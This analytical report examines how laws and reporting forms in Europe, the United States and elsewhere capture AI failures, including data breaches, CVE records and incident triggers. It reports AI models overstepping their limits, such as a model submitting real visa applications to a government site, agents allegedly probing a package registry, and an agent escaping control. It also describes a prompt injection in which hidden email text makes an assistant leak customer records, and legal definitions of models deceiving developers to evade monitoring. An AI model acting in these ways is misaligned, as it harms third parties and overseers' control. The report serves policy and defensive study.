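- Would one or two added questions be enough to identify the type of failure? Analysts could classify incidents whose causes are already known, such as thefts of a model by file and by query, using the present form and then a form with the extra questions. A large improvement would weaken the case for a new system.
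- Do companies disclose more to a body that cannot punish them? This is hard to test, because companies choose what to report. A comparison of what the same company told a regulator and a confidential scheme about the same incident would help.
- How many AI failures never reach any of the existing forms? These might include the unauthorised payments and near misses like the email that a filter stops in time. Better questions would do nothing for such cases, which would need either a wider trigger or a separate report.

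## Which AI failures must be reported at all

The main legal triggers for reporting in Europe and the United States concern leaked data, stopped services, financial losses and injuries. An AI model can fail without causing any of these.

### Leaks, outages and losses

In Europe, the reporting duty most likely to apply to an AI failure is Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An organisation that has a personal data breach must tell its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. A breach means the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or its disclosure to someone not entitled to see it. The travel agency must therefore report the leak of 6,000 records whether an AI assistant, an employee or a burglar took them. But Article 33 would not require an organisation to report that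 its chatbot gave hundreds of customers dangerous medical advice, unless the failure also involved a personal data breach.

Two other EU laws deal with disruption. The NIS2 Directive requires organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, water and digital infrastructure to report any incident that has caused, or could cause, severe disruption to their services. This includes some near misses. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) summarises the timetable: an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of the notification. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major incidents in their computer systems. They must send the first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware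 of it.

In the United States, CIRCIA's 72-hour rule for infrastructure companies was still not final in November 2026. Under a separate rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, companies listed on a stock exchange must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would want to know about it. The rule concerns harm to the company's own systems and information, so it doesn't obviously apply to a developer whose AI agent breaks into someone else's.

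These reporting deadlines are counted from when the organisation notices or assesses the incident, which can be long after it happened. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but a legal deadline counted from awareness would have been running for only a week or two.

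### Two duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has two reporting duties of its own. One, in Article 55, applies to developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*.

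Article 73 applies to providers, the companies that put high-risk AI systems on the market. Such systems include software for sorting job applications, scoring loans or controlling a power grid. Providers report to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act in each country. Under a 2026 amendment, set out in the European Commission's *Article 75*, some report to the AI Office instead, mainly companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model. If a national authority cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about a model, the same article lets it ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The Office must pass on what is relevant within 30 days.

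A serious incident is one in which an AI system's failure leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Article 73* sets a usual deadline of 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. The deadline is ten days for a death and two days for an infrastructure incident or a "widespread infringement", which harms people's shared interests in several member states. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The travel agency's vendor, which rewrote its code within nine hours, was not bound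 by this rule because an email assistant is not a high-risk system.

The Commission's draft guidance takes a broad view of causes. If an AI tool misreads a scan and a doctor makes the wrong diagnosis by relying on it, the tool has indirectly caused the harm. The draft is much stricter about the harm. It gives a significant drop in accuracy and "unexpected system behaviour" as examples of incidents or malfunctions, but neither is reportable unless it leads to one of the four harms. For fundamental rights, the draft requires significant interference on a large scale, although the Act's wording has no such limit.

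Few companies have to report under Article 73 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set their providers' main obligations. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 itself was not postponed, but it is hard to see whom it could bind before the classification rules apply. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect for them will generally be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. The Commission's final guidance on Article 73 was due in August 2025 but had not been published by late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

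Article 55 is in force, but the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, not for the models inside them. The Commission fills this gap with guidelines and a voluntary code of practice that sets staged reporting deadlines for developers who sign it. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that the guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but are not binding. A developer can therefore argue that it does not have to report a break-in that injured nobody and damaged nothing.

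### How the overlap rule works

Many providers of high-risk systems already report failures under other EU laws, and Article 73 exempts them from reporting most of these again under the AI Act. Paragraph 9 applies to Annex III systems whose providers have equivalent reporting duties under another EU law. Paragraph 10 applies to AI systems that are medical devices or safety components of such devices. In both cases, the only failures the provider must report under the AI Act are infringements of fundamental rights. It reports deaths and damage to infrastructure or property only under the other law.

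Suppose an electricity company builds its own AI system for load shedding, which means cutting power to some districts when demand exceeds supply. One evening in 2028, the system misjudges demand and overloads a substation that will take three years to replace. The rule applies as follows:

1. The load-shedding system is high-risk, because Annex III includes safety components used in supplying electricity.
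2. The event is a serious incident. The draft guidance counts the loss of a substation as irreversible if a replacement would take years.
3. Without the overlap rule, the company would have two days to tell the market surveillance authority.
4. The company also has to report under NIS2, which the draft guidance treats as equivalent. Paragraph 9 therefore leaves only infringements of fundamental rights to report under the AI Act.
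5. The overload infringes no such right, so the company sends no AI Act report. It sends its NIS2 early warning within 24 hours and the two later reports after that.

Suppose the system had also used a stand-in for household income to choose which districts to cut off, so that poor areas lost power most often. The draft guidance gives this as an example of discrimination that remains reportable under the AI Act. The AI authority would get a report about the choice of districts but not about the substation, even if both failures came from the same badly trained model.

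The rule has practical advantages. The NIS2 warning arrives a day before an AI Act report would be due, and it goes to an authority that deals with disrupted services. The company's engineers also have only one set of forms to fill in during the outage. The substation failure still leaves a record, but a count kept by the AI authorities would not include it unless the NIS2 authority passed the report on.

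The exemption is less clear if the electricity company buys the system from a software firm. Paragraph 9 refers to *providers* with equivalent duties. The software firm is the provider, but NIS2 may apply only to its customer. Read literally, the paragraph would leave the firm with its full duty under the AI Act. However, the draft guidance describes the exemption as covering the whole sector and does not discuss this case. It also leaves for later how the Act fits with GDPR breach notices.

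If a diagnostic tool misses tumours and a patient dies, the manufacturer reports under medical device law but not under the AI Act. It may have to report under both laws if the tool misses tumours mainly in patients from one ethnic group. The AI Act report makes some sense, because it would reveal a problem with the model that a single death might not. But a tool that misses tumours equally often in every group would never appear in the AI Act's records.

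### State laws and federal demands in the United States

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that all three laws define a critical safety incident as any of the same four kinds of event.

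Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. In two of them, a person is killed or injured because someone steals or tampers with the model's weights, or because the developer loses control of the model. In the third, a catastrophic risk comes true, causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

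California gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027 and allow 72 hours. Fischer and Presta found that, as of the end of November 2026, no escape by an AI agent had clearly met the definition of a reportable incident. California officials reached the same view of the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

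Arnold and Llerena criticise the deception test as partly circular. To know whether an agent deceived its developer, someone has to examine its logs and work out whether it hid what it was doing or merely used every route open to it. An authority would want a report so that it could find this out, but the developer doesn't have to send a report until it has an answer. A developer that doesn't investigate may therefore never have to report.

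Fischer and Presta also find that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such escapes, but the government has started to demand reports anyway. In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A few days later it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a disclosure process. The voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA came out the next day. It defines both control incidents and near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. Companies have a strong incentive to satisfy the White House, but its demand has no settled form, deadline or penalty, which makes it a weak basis for comparing companies' reports.

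### Three events

The visa applications that an Anthropic model filed are a useful test of these rules because the model did something plainly wrong but caused little damage. By Hoefer's account, Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government and made it public in October.

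The facts of the RubyGems incident are in dispute. RubyGems is a public registry from which programmers download code packages. In September 2026 independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

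The table shows how the wording of each rule applies to both events and to the travel agency, assuming the agency does business in Europe and the United States. Only a regulator or a court could settle the doubtful entries.

| Rule and first deadline | Travel agency's assistant | Visa applications | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 33: 72 hours | Yes, for the agency | No known leak of personal data | No known leak of personal data |
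| NIS2: 24 hours | Not for the agency; perhaps for the vendor, if NIS2 covers it | No known disruption | No known disruption |
| DORA: 4 to 24 hours | No, not a financial firm | No | No |
| CIRCIA: 72 hours, not yet final | Probably not, as a small firm | Probably not; no system compromised | Unclear |
| SEC: four business days | Only if the agency is listed and the leak is material | No known harm to the developer's own systems | No known harm to the developer's own systems |
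| AI Act Article 55: no fixed period | Doubtful, and the developer may never hear of it | Probably not; none of the four harms is apparent | Unclear; OpenAI filed no formal report |
| AI Act Article 73: 2 to 15 days, high-risk rules postponed | No, not high-risk | No | No |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315: 24 hours to 15 days | No injury or deception of the developer | No injury; no known deception of the developer | No injury; no known deception of the developer |
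| Voluntary US guidance on control incidents | No, because the instruction came from an attacker | Probably yes | Depends on the disputed facts |

The travel agency clearly has to file one report, because of the data. In the other two cases, the model's behaviour accounts for nearly everything that happened, and no binding rule clearly requires a report. Three events are too few to show how common this gap is, and the events available to examine are a biased sample. GovAI points out that the public learned of recent incidents through independent researchers, government evaluators and voluntary disclosures by the companies involved. Any such comparison therefore omits events that no outsider noticed and no company disclosed.

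Whether OpenAI had to report the RubyGems case depends on Article 55. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, since it notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in but not of RubyGems, nor of a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. The narrow reading is plausible. If OpenAI's account of RubyGems is right, there was no break-in to report, and an authority that received a formal notice whenever an agent downloaded public files would soon start to ignore them. But the AI Office needed to hear about the attempt, whether or not it succeeded, if the researchers are right.

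### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most countries have no laboratory that builds the most capable models, and their authorities see these models only once they are in use. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of the EU and 19 such countries, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom, up to the end of July 2026. It found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose AI, and confirmed 78 cases where no such provision existed.

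Eight countries, including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan, had no such provision. France and Germany had none of their own and relied on EU law. Outside the EU, no developer or other provider in the sample was yet legally required to report a serious AI incident.

Schwab and colleagues tested each provision for four elements: a body to report to, a trigger, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report. They argue that a duty is unenforceable if any element is missing. Only three of the 27 provisions had both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in the EU AI Act, and the third is a Brazilian resolution that gives courts 72 hours to report harmful events involving generative AI. Article 55 fails the test for a deadline because "without undue delay" sets no date. That seems slightly harsh, since a regulator could find that a delay of several months was undue, but a developer cannot know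 in advance how long it has.

Some jurisdictions in the study created channels for AI reports, while others used existing channels for cyber incidents, financial crime, health and data breaches, or online safety. Schwab and colleagues write that a borrowed channel "inherits the trigger it was built for". An AI failure that leaks no personal data, stops no service and produces no suspicious payment may not have to be reported, however severe it is. This can happen even in a country with a general AI law. South Korea has one, but it creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. The country's financial supervisor asks financial companies, in voluntary guidelines, to report AI incidents that could threaten the wider financial system, but a similar failure in a hospital would have no equivalent route.

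A country can keep an existing reporting channel and change what triggers a report. Israel's authority on money laundering tells banks and other firms to file a report when the use of generative AI or deepfakes arouses suspicion. These reports go through the existing channel, but officials can identify the ones that involve AI. India has added AI-assisted exploitation to the events that its cyber agency wants reported within six hours. Older channels also have some features that the AI rules lack. Financial resilience rules require firms to group their incidents and look for common root causes, and Schwab and colleagues found nothing similar in any of the AI instruments they studied.

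The study covers only rules written with general-purpose AI in mind, so its 78 absences do not mean that AI failures in these countries go entirely unreported. Australia's general duty to report serious data breaches, for example, would apply to a leak through an AI assistant. Every duty in the sample requires one organisation to report on what it controls itself, and none of the instruments creates a body whose job is to compare reports across models and developers. This is a more serious problem than the absences for anyone looking for a fault in a widely used model, because the same failure could appear in several companies' products, and each company could comply with the law, without any authority being responsible for noticing the pattern.

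### Why set the threshold high

A high reporting threshold saves companies and authorities work. One reason the EU gave for postponing its high-risk rules was that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Authorities also have to act on the reports they receive, and Article 73 requires them to take appropriate measures within seven days. That is sensible if a patient has died, but it would make no sense for every strange answer from a chatbot, since a popular one may give thousands a day. The Commission's draft guidance defends the focus on serious incidents as a way to filter out reports that require no action.

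Fear of liability is another reason for a high threshold. Hoefer observes that a candid report may show a plaintiff or prosecutor exactly what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. If every near miss required such a document, lawyers might end up writing the reports, and engineers might stop looking for near misses. To reassure companies, the Commission states in its template for reports on general-purpose models that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes, but this doesn't prevent anyone from using the facts in the report. India's guidelines propose a national incident database in which reporting carries no threat of penalty, and GovAI recommends trials of "safe harbour" arrangements to encourage candid, early reports.

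Arnold and Llerena reply that the burden depends on what a report has to contain. The American state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, so a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion is far too high for so little effort. Arnold and Llerena would keep narrow triggers for reports that take a lot of work and use wider ones for brief notices. For most events, they would accept periodic reports in which companies combine and anonymise their incidents, and reserve rapid reporting for the few events that need an urgent response.

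This seems the better arrangement, because the arguments for a high threshold apply mostly to urgent, individual reports. An authority that must act within a week needs to know about the destroyed substation but not the strange answers. Harmless cases matter when an authority is looking for a recurring fault, since the same behaviour may occur hundreds of times before it injures anyone. A quarterly table listing each model version, the number of times it acted outside its instructions, and the number of times a safeguard stopped it would take a developer far less work than hundreds of separate reports. The 20 visa applications could go in one row. The travel agency's blocked email would be harder to include, because the developer would not know about it unless the agency or its vendor reported it.

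## What breach notices say about cause

The travel agency has to report its theft because personal data leaked, but the law does not clearly require it to report the cause. Under Article 33(3) of the GDPR, as Lewik reproduces it, a breach notice must describe the nature of the breach (including, where possible, the kinds and approximate numbers of people and records), give a contact, and describe the likely consequences and the measures the organisation has taken or proposes. An agency that wrote "disclosure of 6,000 customer records by email" would have described the nature of this breach without mentioning the assistant, although one could argue that the nature of a breach includes its cause.

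American rules vary by state. Massachusetts requires a company to tell the attorney general about the nature of a breach but forbids it to include this in the letter to the people affected. Health organisations also report to the US health department, whose public portal sorts breaches into a few types such as theft, loss, improper disposal and "Hacking/IT Incident". The HIPAA Journal's *Report Shows Surge in Malicious Insider Incidents; Mega Data Breaches* (2026) lists seven health breaches that each affected more than a million people in the first half of 2026, all labelled "Hacking/IT Incident". A hospital breach caused by an AI assistant following instructions in a hostile email would probably get the same label as one caused by a lost password.

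Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) uses a more detailed list of breach types. Its *Incident types* includes brute force attacks, cryptographic flaws and data emailed to the wrong recipient. According to notes the ICO published with its 2024 figures, staff choose the type that is the "best fit" and, if several factors contributed, record only the most significant one. The ICO also divides breaches into cyber and non-cyber, and its *Incident categories* defines a cyber breach as one with a clear technological element and a malicious third party. By that definition, a chatbot showing one customer another's file, with no attacker involved, would be a non-cyber breach, as would the loss of a paper file.

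None of these schemes has a category for AI. Neither does a new form that all EU data protection authorities may soon share.

### The draft EU form

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, put a common form for reporting data breaches out for consultation from June to 5 August 2026. The EDPB's *Template for personal data breach notification* (2026) leaves the timetable for using the form to be decided after the consultation. Authorities don't have to adopt the form, but the law firm DLA Piper (2026) expects that most will.

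EDPB's *Template [2026] for personal data breach notification* (2026) has 25 options for the nature of the incident, from ransomware to misdelivered post, and six for the cause. Four of the six combine internal or external with malicious or non-malicious, and the other two are "to be determined" and "unknown".

The travel agency could justify at least four answers to the first question: phishing, an exploited vulnerability, data exfiltration, or personal data sent by mistake. Ten agencies deceived in the same way could therefore end up in four rows of the statistics. All ten would presumably choose "external malicious" as the cause.

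Even an option that fits the breach can hide its cause. The form's option for "sending email to multiple recipients without blind copy" describes the Bee Cheng Hiang breach in Singapore almost perfectly. Choosing it would group that breach with every other mass email that exposed its recipients, most of which presumably had nothing to do with AI-written code.

The form has room for more detail. One mandatory text box is for a description of the incident and, "if possible", its root cause. Another is for the systems, software and services involved. The agency must also name other organisations that played a part, which would normally include the assistant's vendor, and it may attach a copy of the phishing message. If it doesn't have all the facts within 72 hours, it can send an incomplete notice and complete it later. An agency could therefore explain the model's role, but it might not think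 to, since the form's examples of software are accounting and payment systems.

The larger problem with this form is therefore coding, because counting prompt injections would mean reading every text box. The Dutch authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, AP) received more than 44,000 breach notices in 2025, up from about 38,000 the year before, and says the volume forces it to concentrate on the breaches that pose the greatest risks to victims. A language model could now do most of the reading at little cost, but the count would include only incidents where the reporter had mentioned the AI.

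### Proposals to change the form

Alpha Data Consult, a Danish consultancy, objects in its *Consultation response* (2026) that the six options in the question about cause don't cover a breach in which no human acted, such as a fire or a spontaneous technical failure. It would split the question in two, asking first whether the cause was internal, external or "no human actor", and then, only if a human acted, whether the act was intentional.

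Alpha Data Consult doesn't discuss AI, but the change would help describe some AI failures. If an assistant emailed customer records to the wrong person without being asked to, "no human actor" would be a better description than "internal non malicious", which also covers careless employees. However, the "no human actor" category would also include floods.

Alpha Data Consult also proposes that, where a breach is a chain of acts, the category should record the act that started it and the text box should describe the rest. This would make the travel agency's notice less informative, because the chain there began with an email and the model could appear only in the text. The firm proposes this partly because it thinks the cause question allows only one answer, since the form marks another question "Allow multiple" but not this one. That inference is shaky, because the question about types of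 leaked data isn't marked that way either, and most breaches involve several types. Allowing more than one answer would be simpler. Denmark's data protection authority already accepts that one notice can concern several types of incident, as Alpha Data Consult points out.

Two other respondents ask for AI options directly. Tfeyl, a Paris lawyer and data protection officer for several organisations, proposes three in *Contribution to the Public Consultation on the EDPB Template* (2026): disclosure through an AI system's output, poisoning or another attack on a model, and unauthorised access by prompt injection. Tfeyl also wants the form to record whether the breach is a serious incident under the AI Act. *Public Consultation Feedback* (2026), from a privacy practitioner, suggests a longer list that includes personal data uploaded to generative AI tools and AI tools that keep prompts too long.

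Tfeyl's third option would fit the travel agency exactly if someone there had found the white text. An authority could then count thefts by prompt injection, which it can't do with any breach category described here. Neither response includes a request for the model's name or version.

### Three in four American notices omit the attack

These arguments about options assume that companies state a cause, but most public notices in the United States no longer do. The Identity Theft Resource Center (ITRC), a non-profit that helps victims of identity crime, tracked 1,803 data compromises in the first half of 2026. Only 24% of the notices gave any details of how the attackers got in, the lowest share it has recorded (ITRC, *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace*, 2026).

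The share of breach notices that explain the cause has fallen quickly. According to The HIPAA Journal's account of figures from the Identity Theft Resource Center (ITRC), nearly every organisation clearly explained in 2020 how its breach had happened, and 93% did in 2021. The ITRC's *2025 Annual Data Breach Report* (2026) puts the share of notices *without* attack information at 45% in 2023, 65% in 2024 and 70% in 2025. That share has since reached 76%.

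Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, another non-profit, reports a lower figure in its *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026). The organization collects the notices that 20 state agencies and the US health department publish, and groups those that describe the same event. It could not determine the cause of 33.8% of breaches in the first half of 2026, up from 22.6% in 2022.

The two groups probably differ mainly in how much detail they require. The clearinghouse accepts "hacking" as a cause and gives 58% of its events that label, while ITRC also looks for the kind of hacking. Digital Transactions (2026) reports that ITRC classed 972 events as cyberattacks of an unspecified kind, and The HIPAA Journal mentions another 402 that ITRC could not classify at all. Those 402 are 22% of ITRC's total, which is much closer to the clearinghouse's third. So most notices reveal whether there was an attack or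 an accident, but few contain anything more specific.

This is strong evidence against the claim that breach reporting hides the causes of AI failures in particular. If a company won't disclose whether it lost its data to a phishing email or a stolen password, leaving out the name of a model doesn't show that it treats AI differently. The form also doesn't seem to be the main problem, because every state already had a breach law by 2018 and companies went on explaining their breaches for several years after that. James E. Lee, ITRC's president, urges businesses to put transparency ahead of "liability mitigation", which suggests that legal caution explains much of the change. Companies would be just as cautious about answering a new question about AI, at least in documents that the public can read.

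Companies may tell an authority more than they tell the public. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found that 36 states require a report to the attorney general or another agency, but only 21 publish what they receive. More and more of what they publish is a summary table without the company's letter, and these tables usually omit the cause. The share of breaches with a public letter fell from 70% to 62% between 2022 and 2026. The share of unexplained breaches also more than doubled among those whose full letter is public, so missing letters don't fully explain the increase.

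The general silence may still do more damage to knowledge about AI failures than to knowledge about phishing. Although three quarters of notices did not specify the attack, ITRC could still attribute 157 breaches in six months to phishing and similar scams, making them the most common stated cause of cyberattacks. Companies that state a cause use a familiar word for phishing, and everyone counts it the same way. They have no standard way to report prompt injection, and if a company described it as "a malicious email", the breach would be counted as phishing.

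Failures of ordinary shared software are also hard to piece together from breach notices. In April 2026 attackers broke into Canvas, a teaching platform that more than 8,000 institutions use. The breach appears in the public record as 15 filings from four states, which confirm about 18,400 affected people. The attackers claimed 275 million. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse could connect the filings because it had recently started recording which vendor was involved in each breach. Tracing a failure to an AI model would take a further step, because someone would also have to identify the model the vendor used.

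### Chatbots in the Dutch notices

In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) warned that it had received several breach notices about employees who had shared the personal data of patients or customers with AI chatbots. Computable reports that in one case someone at a GP practice entered patients' medical data into a chatbot, against the practice's rules. The AP treats this as a breach because the company behind the chatbot may gain access to data it has no right to see. Security Management adds that staff used assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot to answer customers' questions and summarise large files.

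By the end of 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), was reporting a significant increase in data breaches involving AI chatbots, according to ThreatCluster's *Dutch Watchdog Reports Surge in AI Chatbot Data Breaches*. The AP's yearly breach report, *AI vergroot risico's rond phishing en datalekken* (2026), has a chapter on how AI increases the risks of phishing and data leaks.

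Several notices were enough for the AP to warn the whole country, so ordinary breach reporting can reveal a new problem with AI. But this problem was unusually easy to see, because the GP practice knew who had typed what into which product. The practice could also fix the problem itself, with a rule that staff would follow. The chatbot's behaviour hardly mattered, since the patients' data would have gone to another company even if it had given a perfect summary or no answer at all. This case doesn't show that the AP would notice if ten assistants leaked data because of the same fault in a model.

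### Four leaks coded by hand

Researchers who compare breaches often use VERIS, the coding scheme behind Verizon's yearly breach report. A VERIS record describes who acted, what they did, which asset they affected and how (for example, by exposing confidential data). VERIS sorts actions into seven kinds, none of which is AI: malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental. If a breach involves several kinds, VERIS can record the chain of actions.

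The travel agency theft is hard to classify in VERIS, which counts phishing as a social action, meaning one that deceives or manipulates people. Nobody at the agency had opened the email, so a coder might choose hacking instead. Either choice is defensible, but neither would show whether a language model or a web form had treated data as an instruction.

The causes of three well-known breaches of AI products are easier to identify. In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. By OpenAI's account, the cause was a bug in an open-source library that its servers used to fetch cached data, and the language model was not involved. If a user cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply could go to the next person in the queue. The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period.

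McHire, a recruitment site for McDonald's, uses a Paradox.ai chatbot called Olivia to interview applicants. In 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry logged in to a test account with the password "123456". They then found that they could read other applicants' records, as many as 64 million, by changing a number in a request. The same weakness would have exposed the records if applicants had filled in an ordinary web form instead of talking to a chatbot.

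In August 2025 attackers used stolen access tokens from Drift, an AI chat product sold by Salesloft, to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. These tokens let one program access another without a password, so the attackers didn't need to fool the chatbot. Google estimated that the theft could have affected more than 700 organisations.

The model's behaviour was the cause in a fourth case. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and several universities, asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever. After a while the model began to produce passages from its training data instead, some of which contained real people's contact details. The researchers extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages with about $200 of queries. The text came largely from the public web, so a lawyer might dispute whether this was a reportable breach. But the cause is clear. Training had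 stored the passages in the model's weights, and further training to make it a well-behaved assistant had not stopped it from reproducing them.

The table shows how these four cases might look in VERIS and on the draft EU form. The codes are judgments, and another coder could reasonably change some of them.

| Leak | Cause | VERIS action | Closest options on the draft EU form | Model-level cause? |
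|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT chat titles, 2023 | Caching bug | Error | Data of the wrong person shown, or technical malfunction; internal non-malicious | No |
| McHire, 2025 | Weak password and a missing access check | Hacking, after an error | Unauthorised access, or misconfiguration; external non-malicious | No |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Stolen tokens | Hacking | Data exfiltration; external malicious | No |
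| ChatGPT training data, 2023 | Memorised text | Hacking | Unauthorised access, or data exfiltration; external non-malicious | Yes |

McHire and the memorised text can get the same codes, though one needed a better password and the other a change to how the developer trains or filters its model. A box for "AI involved" wouldn't separate them, because it would apply to all four cases. An authority could therefore see its AI total rise without learning anything about models, though we can't tell from four hand-picked cases how often such a box would mislead.

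A more useful question would be whether the AI system itself produced or sent the data. The people who report a breach can often answer that without knowing why it happened. The answer is no for the chat titles, McHire and Drift, and yes for the memorised text and the travel agency. The answer would sometimes be misleading about the cause. If a faulty database gave a chatbot the wrong customer's file, the chatbot would produce the data but the fault would be in the database. The answer would also be no for the Bee Cheng Hiang case, even though the AI tool wrote the program that sent the emails.

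Finding the cause takes much more information, especially for AI agents, which work through many steps. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a security report about an agent should contain. It recommends including the messages the agent exchanged, the tools it used, what it read from and wrote to its memory, and how much it could do without approval. A poisoned note in an agent's memory might do nothing for weeks before it leads to a leak, so a description of the email that leaked the data could miss where the attack began. The draft EU form would allow all of this as text or an attachment but has no fields specifically for it.

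Pustozerova and colleagues also report that attacks designed for AI have produced a large academic literature but relatively few documented incidents in real use. Attackers still mostly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and compromised suppliers, which are cheaper and more reliable. If that remains true, most breaches of AI products will look like McHire or Drift, and the existing categories will describe them reasonably well. But the scarcity of documented cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because breach notices are one of the places where such cases would have to appear.

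## What CVE records say about AI flaws

A CVE record can describe a flaw that nobody has exploited yet, whereas a company sends a breach notice only after data has leaked. Ways to attack AI could therefore appear in the CVE list before they appear anywhere else. Whether the records mention the model depends on who writes them and which rules those writers follow.

### How a flaw gets a number

Suppose a security researcher, rather than a thief, had discovered that the travel agency's assistant obeys hidden text. The researcher would contact a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to assign CVE numbers and publish the records. Many CNAs are software companies that cover their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) give the first chance to assign a number to the CNA that best covers the product, which is often its maker.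 If the flaw is already public and that CNA refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root has another CNA assign the number.

The assistant's flaw easily counts as a vulnerability, because it lets a stranger obtain confidential customer records. Under the rules, a CNA that still can't decide whether a flaw qualifies after a good-faith effort should assign a number, so that people can identify and discuss the problem. CNAs may not assign or refuse a number solely because of the type of technology, including AI.

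The CNA then writes the record, which must name at least one affected product, identify the type of flaw, describe the flaw in prose and link to a public source. The CNA should use one or more CWE labels for the type. Many records also have a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score combines the answers to fixed questions, such as whether an attacker can work over a network, whether the attacker needs an account, and how badly the attack would damage confidentiality. It doesn't include the share of attempts that succeed, which is one of the most useful facts about an attack on a language model.

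These rules don't require a CNA to name a model. A record should identify the vulnerable components, but only in enough detail to distinguish the flaw from others. The travel agency's vendor could do that by naming its assistant and the feature that reads email. It could also add one line naming the model as a component.

### Which AI flaws qualify

The CVE Program spent much of 2025 working out how its rules apply to AI. A survey by its AI working group had produced "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program, 2025). In January the CVE Board, which oversees the programme, agreed to a blog post about the group's recommendations (CVE Board, 2025). The post appeared on 18 February (CVE Program, 2025), and the group asked other AI specialists and CNAs for comments.

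By October the working group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. The draft was meant to clarify when flaws such as prompt injection should get a CVE number. It also covered deserialisation bugs, in which loading a saved model file can run code an attacker has hidden in it. The group emphasised that most problems arise in the applications of AI models rather than in the models, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2025). NVIDIA takes a similar position and would give almost no model a CVE number.

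The working group's view fits existing records. *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story*, an analysis by the security company Expel, counts 50 CVE records associated with Claude, Anthropic's family of models. It attributes all of the exposure to the tools around the models, such as Claude Code, which can run commands and read files on a programmer's computer.

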